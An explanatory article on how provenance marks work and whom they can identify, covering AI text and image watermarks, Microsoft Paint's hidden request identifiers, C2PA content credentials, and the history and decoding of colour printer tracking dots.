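# Who AI Provenance Marks Can Identify, Who Can Read Them, and Who Bears the Privacy Cost

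## What is a traceable output, and who is involved?

A provenance mark is a signal that shows where a document, image or recording came from. Printers, cameras, photo editors and AI services add these marks to what they produce, often invisibly. An output is traceable when someone can follow its mark back to a source. The source may be as broad as a company's software or as specific as one machine or one account, and an account may lead to a person.

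Suppose an employee wants to mock a decision by her managers. At home, on a recent laptop that Microsoft sells as a Copilot+ PC, she opens Paint, types a description and lets the program's AI draw a cartoon. She turns off the small Copilot logo that Paint can add to AI pictures, then sends the cartoon to the whole office from an anonymous address. The cartoon still contains a hidden number. In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, Li (2026) reverse-engineered the program and traced the number through it. Paint sends the typed description to a Microsoft server for moderation, and the server returns the moderated description with a 16-byte number. The laptop then draws the picture itself, and Paint hides the number in the pixels, whatever the logo setting. If Paint can't hide the number, it reports an error and the user gets no picture.

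The number doesn't contain the employee's name. It identifies one request to one server, and Microsoft could trace it to her only with a record linking the number to her account. Software designed this way works the same whether or not the company keeps such a record, so no one can tell from the picture alone how exposed she is. Owners of colour laser printers were in much the same position for years, because many of those machines print tiny coded dots on the page.

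### The basic terms

*Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside its visible content. A holiday photo often includes the date and the camera model. A *watermark* is embedded in the words, pixels or printed page, so anyone who copies the content also copies the mark. The number in the cartoon is a watermark. A screenshot of a photo does not keep the photo's metadata, but engineers design watermarks to survive that sort of handling, with mixed success.

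A *zero-bit* watermark can only be present or absent. It is like the dye that some countries add to untaxed diesel. An inspector who finds the dye learns what kind of fuel is in the tank but not who bought it. A *multi-bit* watermark contains a message, such as a number. When a service issues a new number each time it generates an output, as Microsoft's server does for Paint, the number is a *request identifier*. It is useless to anyone without access to the service's records.

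A *key* is a secret, such as a long random number stored on a company's server, that a program needs to write a watermark and, in most systems, to find it. A *detector* is a tool that tests an output for a mark, such as a web page where a picture editor can upload a photo to learn whether a certain company's AI made it. A *content credential* is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, such as a note inside an image file in which a software company certifies that its AI tool created the picture.

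*Attribution* means using a mark to name the account or device that an output came from. *Linkability* is weaker and means being able to tell that two outputs share a source without knowing who the source is. If two anonymous leaflets contain the same printer's serial number, anyone who can decode it knows that they came from one machine. A single signed letter from that machine may then be enough to identify who wrote both.

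### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company's public explanation of the mark in its Claude models, gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Ordinarily a random number settles the choice. A watermarking model instead uses the key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, because the model still writes "grey" in some sentences and "overcast" in others. But someone who holds the key can later redo the calculation at each position in the text and see how often the words agree with it. Where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =", the key cannot affect the choice, so the watermark leaves no trace.

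The final check is an ordinary statistical test. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, describes the version used in Claude's family of watermarks. The detector uses the key to give each token several scores of 0 or 1, one for each of what the designers call layers. In human writing each score is in effect a fair coin flip, so the average is near ½, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4mn)) for n tokens and m layers. In watermarked text the average is higher. With one layer and 400 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.025, so an average of 0.6 is four standard deviations above chance, which almost never happens by luck. With only 25 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the same average could easily occur by chance, which is why detectors do badly on short passages.

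According to Anthropic, even a strong result gives only the likelihood that Claude was involved in a text at some point, and it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The mark is zero-bit and contains no information about the user.

### How a signed file record works

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project with more than 300 member organisations and individuals. C2PA (2025) describes three parts. The *assertions* are statements about the file, such as that a program created it or that someone edited it. One compulsory assertion ties the record to the file, typically through a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The *claim* gathers the assertions together. The *signature*, made with the signer's private key, covers the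 whole record. A reader's software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers, much as a web browser does for a bank's site.

If everything matches, the reader knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA expressly does not vouch for the truth of the statements in the record. When the signer is a software company, the signature identifies the company, and the record identifies the person using the software only if one of its assertions names them.

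Many social media platforms lose these records when they resize a picture. C2PA's optional remedy combines the two techniques. The software hides a watermark with a unique identifier in the picture and stores a copy of the signed record in an online repository. Anyone who finds the picture later can extract the identifier and look up the record. A watermark that contains only a number can therefore lead to a detailed history of the picture, and whoever runs the repository partly decides how much of that history the public sees.

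### The people around an output

The employee with the cartoon is the *user*, the person who prints, generates or edits the output. Her colleagues are *readers*, who receive or see it. A reader who wants to test the output also risks his privacy, because uploading a document to a detector shows the detector's owner what he has been reading. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, was early to raise this problem and asked what a detection service should be allowed to keep.

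The *operator* runs the AI service and holds its account records. Several companies may share this role. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's text watermark comes from the model itself, so it also appears in text that customers obtain through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A firm that builds a writing app on such a service may know its customers by name, while the company whose watermark is in their text has never dealt with them. Tracing the text to a person would also require the app's records.

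*Device makers* build the printers, cameras and phones. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that California extended its AI Transparency Act in 2025 to manufacturers of capture devices, which record real scenes. *Public authorities* write the rules and also read the marks. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, promise regulators and police free use of their detectors with no limit on volume, and promise the same to journalists, independent researchers and others.

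The people involved also include those whom abusive content harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis available to California legislators when they revised the Act, gives several examples. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. In Hong Kong, a multinational lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call in which every other participant was fake, including the chief financial officer who ordered the transfers.

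Writers on the subject use "user" and "end user" both for the person who makes an output and for the person who encounters it. The glossary of the European Commission's Code defines an end-user as a person exposed to the content, and a user as someone who works with the AI system. Yet the Code's passage on metadata mentions private information inserted "upon request of an end-user", which only makes sense if the end-user is generating the file. The commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 are also inconsistent. In the passages that Srinivasan quotes, the companies promise to ensure that "users know when content is AI generated", meaning readers, and may leave out "any identifying user information", meaning information about the person who wrote the prompt. A promise to "inform users" could therefore refer to either group. From here on, *user* means only the person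 who makes the output and *reader* only the person who encounters it.

### "AI made this" and "this person made this"

The two cases from the California analysis call for different marks. A reliable sign that the video was synthetic might have stopped the transfers if the Hong Kong employee had seen it in time. Such a sign helps the girls at the middle school much less, because they already know the pictures are fake. They may not know who made the pictures, and a mark showing only that AI was used would not identify that person.

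However, a mark that identifies the user does so for every user, including those with good reason to hide. Access Now's *Watermarking & generative AI*, a position piece from the digital rights group, warns that authorities could use such marks to identify dissidents or expose whistleblowers. The group regards marks that identify only the AI model as less dangerous, but not harmless. It gives the example of a dyslexic writer who uses ChatGPT to make her prose clearer. Readers then dismiss the work as a machine's, so she loses credit for her own ideas even though the mark doesn't identify her.

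The statements "AI made this" and "this person made this" also go beyond what a mark can usually support. A mark tends to show only that an AI tool handled the content at some stage, or that a certain account sent a request. Someone other than the account's owner may have sent that request, using a shared password, a borrowed laptop or, occasionally, a stolen account.

California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) tried to put the distinction into law. It defined *system provenance data* as information about the type of device or service behind a piece of content, or about the content's authenticity, that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. *Personal provenance data* covered personal information and any unique device, system or service information "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". (The bill that revised the Act in 2026 dropped the second term,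 at least in the June draft analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.) A request identifier is hard to classify under these definitions. The number in the employee's cartoon looks personal while the operator keeps a log that joins numbers to accounts, but the same number no longer leads to her once the operator deletes the log.

### Four separate questions

Marking raises four separate questions: what information the mark contains, who can read it, who can link it to a person, and whether anyone told the user about it. Arguments about marking often go wrong because people answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

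An image file can carry a content credential recording that Claude processed it. This mark names an AI tool but gives readers no way to link the file to a person. Anyone can read it using Anthropic's free public checker, and the company has published an account of the practice for its users.

The number in the Paint cartoon differs in almost every respect. A skilled outsider might extract it, but would get only 16 bytes that mean nothing to a human reader. Only Microsoft could link it to an account, and only if it has kept the necessary record. Li notes that Microsoft does disclose the metadata Paint adds to AI images, but a user who sets the visible logo to "Never" could easily believe she has turned off all marking.

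Restricting who can read a mark does not make the mark personal. For example, Claude's text watermark identifies nobody, but Anthropic currently limits its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, newsrooms and researchers, plus some business customers.

The third question is the hardest to answer by examining a mark, because the link to a person may lie entirely outside it. The European Commission's Code encourages companies to record the time of generation in a file's metadata and to keep privacy-sensitive information out. But an operator with detailed logs could use a time accurate to the second to narrow millions of requests to a handful. An operator that stores its outputs with its account records doesn't need a mark, since it can search for the text. The Code permits companies to log outputs as an optional extra, provided that they protect privacy and give users control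 over what is logged and how long it is kept. It also specifies that this option is not a general commitment to retain prompts. A user who wants to know whether an output can be traced to her therefore has to ask about the operator's records as well as the mark.

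## What did printer dots and other hidden document marks reveal, and to whom?

Printer dots, like the number in the Paint cartoon, could identify a person through records that someone kept. For about twenty years, most owners of colour laser printers did not know about the dots or the records.

### Why printer makers began to mark pages

Investigators could trace some copies even before hidden codes existed, but only roughly. *Tracing Paper*, Anzuoni's history of printer codes for the magazine *Logic*, describes a 1971 case in which activists raided a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to news organisations. Xerox helped the FBI trace the copies to a model, the Xerox 660, and supplied a list of customers who leased it, but then refused to do more. The FBI had more than 200 agents on the case and never prosecuted anyone.

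A serial number identifies one machine rather than everyone who has that model. Governments wanted the serial number because they feared that people would use the new colour copiers to copy banknotes. In *Colour laser printer technology used to track documents*, a 2004 PC World report reprinted by IT World Canada, Xerox senior research fellow Peter Crean said that the company had developed the first code about twenty years earlier, after several countries expressed concern about letting it sell the machines there. Anzuoni adds that Japan was the first government to require a code, and that Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture, designed the yellow dots in the mid-1980s. Canon developed its own code in the same period. The United States had no law requiring one, but Anzuoni cites industry insiders who said American officials made clear that a machine without traceable marks might be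 hard to sell there.

Central banks then organised the tracing. In 1993 central bankers and banknote printers from the G-10, a group of rich countries, formed a committee called Special Study Group 2. O'Huiginn's *Tracking dots in printers* (2016) uses government documents to reconstruct how the committee's system worked. An investigator scanned a suspect note into a program called BITMAP, which identified the manufacturer of the machine used to make it. The investigator then asked the manufacturer which machine it was. BITMAP came with the name of a designated contact at each of Canon, Xerox and Konica. Not every manufacturer cooperated fully, but the committee reported in 1998 that manufacturers would continue to identify specific copiers "at no additional cost". By then it had also begun to ask whether the same methods would work for scanners and computers.

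### How the public found out

In October 2004 the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police in the Netherlands were using hidden printer codes to investigate a gang suspected of large-scale ticket forgery. Indymedia UK (2005), which reposted the story, describes a yellow code that fits on a line 0.1 millimetres thick. Police could trace the code to the country and dealer that had received the printer, and the dealer could direct them to the shop that sold it. A national police spokesman said the method had worked before but gave no details. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* recounts that on 27 October members of the Dutch parliament asked the economics minister to list the makers involved and explain the secrecy.

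The PC World report followed in November. Crean told the magazine that Xerox put each machine's serial number in every printout and called the dots "a trail back to you, like a license plate". A chip near the laser added them about 20 billionths of a second before printing, and an owner who tried to disable it would probably break the printer. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the US Secret Service, which investigates forged currency, said the government read the dots only in criminal cases. Some machines also recorded the date and time, which neither she nor Crean mentioned.

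In 2005, researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, tried to learn what the dots contained by printing test sheets in San Francisco copy shops and examining them under a microscope. According to EFF's account of the project, they found that a magnifying glass and a blue LED light were enough to see the dots, because yellow dots look black in blue light. Xerox pages repeated a small rectangular pattern. Canon pages also had yellow dots, but not in a rectangle, and the researchers had no method for analysing them. They converted the Xerox patterns into binary numbers but could not interpret them, because they did not have the machines' serial numbers for comparison. They also worried that the values might be encrypted.

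That July EFF (2005) asked the Secret Service for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, including the names of everyone who could decode the marks and any cases in which an agency had used them to identify anonymous letters or pamphlets. The researchers worked out the code without the government's help by comparing test pages that supporters sent in from other printers. In October 2005 EFF announced that it could read the dots from one line of Xerox printers, the DocuColor.

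### Reading a Xerox grid

The code wasn't encrypted. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows deep, which the printer repeats across the page. The top row and the leftmost column are used only for error checking. That leaves 14 columns with seven positions each, worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom. A column's value is the sum of the positions that contain a dot.

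The serial number occupies columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, in that order, with two decimal digits in each. EFF's example is 00654321, which splits into 00, 65, 43 and 21. In seven-bit binary these are 0000000, 1000001, 0101011 and 0010101. Each 1 is printed as a dot, so 43 has four dots (32 + 8 + 2 + 1).

The printer then adds the check dots. Under *odd parity*, every column must contain an odd number of dots in total, so the printer puts a dot in the top row whenever the other seven positions contain an even number. Here 00, 65 and 43 each get a parity dot, and 21 doesn't. On the page, from left to right, the four columns look like this:

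| Row | Column 11 | Column 12 | Column 13 | Column 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | – | ● | ● | ● |
| 64 | – | – | ● | – |
| 32 | – | ● | – | – |
| 16 | ● | – | – | – |
| 8 | – | ● | – | – |
| 4 | ● | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | ● | – | – |
| 1 | ● | ● | ● | – |
| **Value** | **21** | **43** | **65** | **00** |

The leftmost column of the grid checks the rows in the same way. Suppose a speck of dirt looks like an extra dot in column 13, in the row worth 4. The 65 becomes 69, but column 13 now has four dots and the row worth 4 also has an even number, so the false dot must be where they cross.

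The date and time are encoded the same way. Column 8 contains the last two digits of the year, column 7 the month, column 6 the day, column 5 the hour and column 2 the minute. The patterns EFF published before it could read them include one from a DocuColor 12 in a copy shop at 201 Sacramento Street, San Francisco. In that pattern, columns 8, 7 and 6 contain 5, 6 and 21, and columns 5 and 2 contain 12 and 50, so the page was printed at 12:50 on 21 June 2005 by the machine's clock. Columns 14 to 11 contain 21, 05, 28 and 57, so the serial number is 21052857. Every row and column of the pattern passes the parity check.

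The dots are useful even without a company's records, unlike the number in a Paint picture. Anyone with EFF's guide can work out when a DocuColor printed a page and link it to other pages from the same machine.

### Who could read the code, and how many printers had one

Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read its dots, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. The claim was already doubtful, since makers had been identifying individual copiers for the police since the 1990s. Less than a year after the PC World report, an EFF staff technologist, an intern and a few volunteers disproved it for the DocuColor. EFF put a free decoding program on its website, so anyone with a blue light and enough time could read that printer's dots.

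The code had no key and relied on the secrecy of its layout, so one successful decoding made every DocuColor page that used it readable, including those already in filing cabinets. Makers couldn't recall or alter those pages, but they could change the code in later machines, and Anzuoni reports that Xerox eventually abandoned the original grid. When Anzuoni tried newer decoding software on a page from a Xerox PrimeLink C9065, it found nothing. It also failed on a page from a smaller DocuColor, even though ultraviolet light showed the dots. Outsiders can therefore read some printers' marks but can only detect others.

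EFF's list of printers, which it no longer updates, gives an idea of how common the dots were. Testers found them on every Dell, Epson and Kyocera model they examined and on nearly every Canon. They found none on 14 Oki models or four Samsung models. But a "no" on the list means only that nobody saw yellow dots, and the printer could use some other mark. In 2015 EFF added a warning that documents released to it suggested a secret agreement between governments and all major makers of colour laser printers, though it said it didn't know whether this was correct. In 2017 it said all recent commercial colour laser printers were likely to print some kind of tracking code, not necessarily in yellow dots.

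TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) is the largest survey in this record, covering 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. It describes previously undescribed types of pattern and concludes that the dots appear in "almost all color prints". The sample supports the view that marking was industry-wide, but it is weaker evidence for an exact share because the prints were not from a random selection of printers in use, and some came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005.

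### From a serial number to a person

The dots identify a machine, so an investigator also needs records to identify a person. Pagano told PC World that in the United States, the Secret Service examined the forgery, worked out the machine's brand and serial number, and contacted the company. Some makers, including Xerox, had a customer database and shared the information. EFF explained that a distributor that had sold the machine could search its own database for the buyer.

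The printer's purchaser may not be the person who printed the page. The serial number from Sacramento Street would have led an investigator to a copy shop where the researchers were customers. To identify them, the investigator would have needed the shop's receipts or perhaps its security footage, and could have used the time encoded in the dots to narrow the search. The time also makes the dots revealing in an office, where many people may share a printer, because an employer that logs print jobs can check who used a certain machine at a certain minute.

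Access to the customer records depended largely on the maker's policy. Crean told EFF that Xerox considered each Secret Service request individually and identified machines only when the document was suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. EFF called this somewhat comforting, if true, but pointed out that no law held Xerox or the government to it. The group also couldn't rule out that the government already had a maker's complete customer list and could search it without asking. (What this meant for people who print anonymously is a matter for a later section.)

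### What makers and governments disclosed

Xerox told at least some of its buyers about the marks. In its request to the Secret Service, EFF quoted a German product sheet for the DocuColor 5252, which describes an anti-counterfeiting system that marks pages and recognises banknotes. In EFF's translation, "Each copy is tagged with a marker" that makes it possible, if necessary, to identify the printing system, and the code "is not visible under normal conditions". The sheet attributes the system to a *Forderung*, or demand, from many governments, which EFF translated more mildly as their "standards". A careful German buyer could have learned from this passage that copies could be traced to the machine, but not that the code might also contain the date and time.

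Toshiba also acknowledged the practice. EFF's list cites a manufacturer's statement for 13 Toshiba models. Canon's American branch declined to comment to PC World. When the Dresden researchers approached manufacturers more than a decade later, most declined to comment. One referred them to Germany's central bank and to an international group of central banks that works against counterfeiting, but neither could tell the researchers anything.

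*Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (Schneier, 2014) reports that some printer makers had acknowledged the marks in their documentation and others hadn't, but none had explained exactly how the marks worked or how much they recorded. This is more accurate than EFF's statement that printer companies don't disclose the tracking to their customers, or Anzuoni's similar claim about the early years. The German product sheet shows that such claims are slightly too strong. No law required the marks or prevented makers from letting customers opt out.

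Official information came out slowly. EFF eventually sent information requests to ten federal agencies and reports that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released documents in December 2008.

In November 2007, Satu Hassi, a Finnish Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether printer makers' practices, "including their disclosures to consumers", complied with European data protection and consumer protection law, as quoted in OUT-LAW News' *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law*. PrintWeek's *Digital press manufacturers' ID schemes may breach human rights* reported that she also pointed out that makers had not publicly described what the codes contained.

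Franco Frattini, the commissioner responsible for justice, replied on 23 January in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (Frattini, 2008). His answer was more cautious than the headlines about it. He knew of no European or national law specific to tracking mechanisms in printers. He wrote that the information in the codes did not necessarily relate to an identifiable person, and that when it did not, it was not personal data. But to the extent that someone could be identified from a printed page, the processing "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", namely privacy and private life, and might also violate the right to data protection. The EU's data protection directive applied whatever technology was involved.

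The answer therefore depended on whether anyone could link a serial number to a person, which is also the difficulty with request identifiers under California's definitions. Frattini didn't say whether makers or police could do so in practice, although Dutch police had said three years earlier that this was possible. He also didn't answer the part of the question about what makers told consumers. EFF welcomed the reply and asked whether the United States was sharing its knowledge of the codes with European governments, and which other governments had that knowledge.

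### What identified Reality Winner

In May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), printed a top-secret report and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The FBI's sworn statements describe identifying her by means other than printer dots. Still, the best-known story about the dots is that they caught her, and a year later the Dresden researchers' university wrote that she "reportedly was identified and convicted based on the yellow dots".

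In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017) sets out the evidence for Winner's arrest. He wrote that a news outlet contacted the agency on 30 May about a coming story and gave it a copy of the document. The pages appeared to be folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency checked who had accessed the report and found that six people had printed it. It then examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with the outlet. On 3 June she admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report, taken it from her office and sent it by post.

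Garrick (2017) gives more detail in *Application for a Search Warrant*. In the emails, which were from March and unrelated to the leak, Winner appeared to be asking for podcast transcripts. Her computer history showed that she had searched for the report and printed it on 9 May, and that she printed no other intelligence report that month. A reporter had also sent photographs of the pages to another government contractor to check whether they were genuine, and told him that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived.

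On 6 June, the day after her arrest became public, people noticed the dots in The Intercept's published scans. Errata Security (2017), a blog by the security researcher Robert Graham, showed readers how to zoom in on a white part of the page and copy the pattern into EFF's online program. The dots encoded a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017 and a number that Fortune (2017) broke down into model 54 and serial number 29535218. Graham argued that the NSA could match these details to a person because it logs every print job.

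Nobody has shown publicly that the printer dots helped identify Winner. Neither affidavit mentions them, and the audit that Garrick describes didn't require them. The NSA had a copy of the report, so it could search its logs for everyone who had printed it without knowing which printer was involved. But Garrick stated in both affidavits that he had not included everything he knew. The NSA may have read the dots and used the time to single out Winner among the six, or to confirm what it had already found. The public record establishes only that the dots were on the published pages and that their date agrees with the FBI's. Strangers could read the time and the serial number within a day of publication, but they would have needed the NSA's logs to connect them to a name.

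### The Pokémon cards

In 2025 card collectors used the same code to expose a forgery, without help from the police or a printer company. Auction houses had been selling Pokémon cards they described as prototypes from the mid-1990s. CGC, a company that grades and authenticates collectables, had certified the cards with the help of Takumi Akabane, one of the game's original creators. Individual cards had sold for between $1,000 and more than $200,000, according to Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes* (2025).

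A collector who had bought some of the Pokemon playtest cards checked high-resolution images of them for yellow dots. pfm (2025), in *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*, explains that many of the cards had the 15-by-8 grid that EFF had decoded twenty years earlier, and that column 8, which encodes the year, contained 24. Many cards carried the same serial number, including one that Akabane had signed in front of CGC's witnesses. Cardlines gives one decoded date as 29 June 2024, four weeks after CGC published an article about the cards.

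A wrong date could mean that a printer's clock was wrong. But pfm also found a second type of pattern on other cards, and thought it contained the code of a printer model manufactured around 2016. If so, nobody could have printed those cards in the 1990s, regardless of the clock setting. A few cards had dots dating them to 1996, and others had no dots, which left their age uncertain.

CGC asked owners to return the cards for inspection. cllct's *CGC recalls more than 1,500 Pokémon cards amid forgery investigation* put sales at more than $1 million, while pfm thought they probably exceeded $10 million. Some buyers later said on the same forum that they had received full refunds. The dots linked the cards to one another and to a year, which was all the buyers needed, but didn't show who had made the cards. Kotaku reported at the time that it was unclear whether Akabane had known or had also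 been deceived.

### Two digital precedents

Microsoft's Office 97 put a comparable mark in its files, a hidden identifier that the programmer Richard Smith drew attention to in March 1999. If the computer had a network card, part of the identifier came from the card's hardware address, which is meant to be unique. The identifier could therefore link two unsigned documents to the same computer. Smith also found that the Windows 98 registration program could send a hardware identifier to Microsoft along with the customer's name, even if the customer had chosen not to send hardware details. That raised the possibility of a database linking documents to people. Microsoft promised to delete any identifiers it had collected improperly and released a tool for removing the identifier from existing Office files.

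In 2012, players of the online game World of Warcraft discovered that its screenshot function hid a repeating pattern in their pictures. Kotaku reported that the pattern contained an account ID, the server and the time, but no password. Blizzard, the game's publisher, could use it to trace a leaked picture to an account, and a determined outsider could use it to discover that several characters belonged to one player. Anyone could reveal the pattern by taking a screenshot of something white and sharpening it in a free image editor. Comments on *Steganography in the Wild* (Schneier, 2012) suggested two weaknesses. One commenter said the watermark didn't exist because every pixel in the sample he had downloaded was pure white, but withdrew the claim after seeing the original files. Resizing had apparently erased the mark from his copy. Another pointed out that a player who altered the game's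 software could insert someone else's account ID and frame them. Blizzard had not replied to Kotaku's request for comment when Kotaku published its report.

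## What do marks in AI text and images carry today?

The World of Warcraft pattern contained an account ID. As of late 2026, none of the largest AI companies describes putting such a direct identifier in its marks. Anthropic and OpenAI say theirs contain no details about the user. Microsoft's Paint and Photos hide a new number in each AI picture, and Google's image watermark has room for a message. Either could lead to a user if the company kept records linking the mark to that user.

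### Claude's text watermark

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The method uses a key to choose words, which Anthropic compares to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves still look random, but anyone who knows pi can later check whether they match its digits.

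The comparison also helps explain how such a watermark can contain nothing about the user. If the players at every table use pi, a record of the moves can show that a game used pi but not who was playing. If each table had its own book of digits, the record could identify the table and therefore its players. A company could likewise give each customer a separate key and, when a text leaked, try every key until one matched. The watermark would still be zero-bit, but the matching key would identify the customer. Anthropic's promise rules this out, because the company states that "nothing in the watermark, or its key" would let anyone recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats.

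Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's promise that the mark carries no information about the user, because they can't see the key and the detector gives only a likelihood. Still, the method works without user information, so Anthropic would have had to build something extra to include it. The promise doesn't cover any conversations that Anthropic stores with account details.

European law prompted the change, but Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, and by then Anthropic listed 19 models that support the mark. Anthropic describes no setting that lets users turn the mark off. Developers can partly avoid it on six of the older models, where it may be unreliable if they change the *temperature*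 or similar settings, which control how random the model's word choices are.

The strength of the watermark depends on how many words Claude chose. A translation by Claude gets the full watermark, while computer code gets little outside its comments, because changing the wording of a program often breaks it. Axios warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a release written by a person could put an AI mark on it. That is right for a translation, but if Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, it may change too few words for anyone to detect the watermark, according to Anthropic. Any watermark would connect the release to Claude and not to the press officer, as would Claude's content credentials.

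### The number in Paint and Photos

Li published his analysis of Paint a week after Anthropic's announcement. He looked for a hidden mark partly because of that announcement and partly because a file called Watermarker.dll, at 1.67 megabytes, seemed far too large for software that stamps a small logo on a picture.

According to CyberInsider, Paint sends the prompt and the chosen picture style to Microsoft's server, which returns the moderated prompt with two numbers. One identifies the prompt request. The other, called watermarkId, is the number that Paint hides in the picture. It is a GUID (globally unique identifier), a standard 128-bit format for labeling many things without repeating a label. The format allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, so Microsoft won't run out of new numbers. Paint would not need to hide a number just to mark a picture as AI-made.

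Paint adds a byte to each end of the number before hiding it. The first byte is always the same, and the last is the remainder when the sum of the number's 16 bytes is divided by 256. A program that reads the picture could use these two bytes to reject a misread number, much as the parity dots on a DocuColor page reveal errors caused by dirt. Paint spreads the resulting 144 bits across the picture, hiding each at least three times. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* reports that this changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels, or about 74%, in a 512-by-512 test picture. The changes are too small for a viewer to notice.

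Paint also writes the number into the picture's content credential. In an example Li captured, the credential listed the hiding method as com.microsoft.invismark.1. That name matches a method Microsoft's own researchers published in *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024). *InvisMark* hides 256 bits in a picture and presents this as enough for a UUID, another term for a GUID, with room to correct errors. Microsoft's researchers were therefore planning for marks with unique identifiers about two years before Li found one in Paint.

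Because the credential repeats the number, someone with the original file can read it in software that displays the full record, without decoding the pixels. A screenshot removes the credential but may leave the copy in the pixels. Office Watch expects that copy to survive ordinary editing, though it cites no test. The duplication may have a purpose unrelated to identifying users. It fits C2PA's remedy for lost metadata, which uses a number in the pixels to find a stored copy of the signed record.

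Photos uses the same mechanism in two of its AI tools. Paint withholds the picture if watermarking fails, whereas Photos logs an error and still delivers it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

### Can Microsoft trace the number to an account?

Li examined the software on a computer, which can't reveal what Microsoft stores on its servers, but Microsoft's documentation reveals some of it. Microsoft requires people to sign in with a Microsoft account and stay online to use Cocreator, one of Paint's AI tools, even though the laptop draws the picture. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* states that the company collects "device and user identifiers, along with the user prompts" to prevent and monitor abuse. The Cocreator page had the same wording in 2024, and Microsoft was still using that wording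 in April 2026.

Microsoft also warns that it may suspend people who repeatedly try to create harmful content, which would be hard to do without connecting prompts to accounts. It requires an account in Photos too, and collects data on prompts and how the app responded to them so that it can investigate harmful content.

Microsoft can probably tell which account made the request when the server issues a number, but it may not save the number with the account. The server could log the prompt for abuse monitoring without storing the watermark number, or it could store both and delete them a week later. Office Watch called on Microsoft to state how long it keeps any link between prompts and numbers and who can search it. The reports by Office Watch, CyberInsider and Tom's Hardware include no reply from the company.

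The answer matters because Microsoft says it does not store the pictures that people generate. If so, it can't trace a picture by looking for a matching copy in its own files, and the hidden number is its most obvious way to identify the user. Office Watch reports that Paint sends the finished picture to Microsoft, which signs the content credential, but it could do so without keeping the picture. Paint also sends the previous request's number with each new prompt, so Microsoft could connect prompts from one session if it kept those numbers.

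Some reports claim more than this evidence supports. Office Watch calls the number a "per user tracking tag", but Li showed only that it is specific to a request. The title of a forum post by nicolaasjan, *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, also overstates the evidence. The news report reproduced in the post says only that Microsoft could in theory identify users if it associates each prompt with the person who sent it.

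0dev's *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Hidden 128-Bit Device Identifiers in AI Images* mistakes the number in Paint for a Global Device Identifier (GDID), a persistent number for a Windows device. CyberInsider and Tom's Hardware both distinguish the two. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, and CyberInsider notes that investigators had recently used identifiers held by Microsoft to connect online activity to a particular Windows device.

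The distinction matters to the employee who sent her colleagues a cartoon. If Paint hid a device identifier, anyone who could read it could tell that two anonymous cartoons came from the same laptop, just as a DocuColor's serial number links its pages. With a new number for each request, her managers could read the numbers in both cartoons and still not know that one person had made them. To find out, they would need Microsoft's records, if Microsoft has kept them.

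### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI adds both a content credential and a version of Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT or the OpenAI API. Audio gets a SynthID watermark, and PDFs from supported tools get content credentials. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. On 5 October, OpenAI set out its plans for text in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

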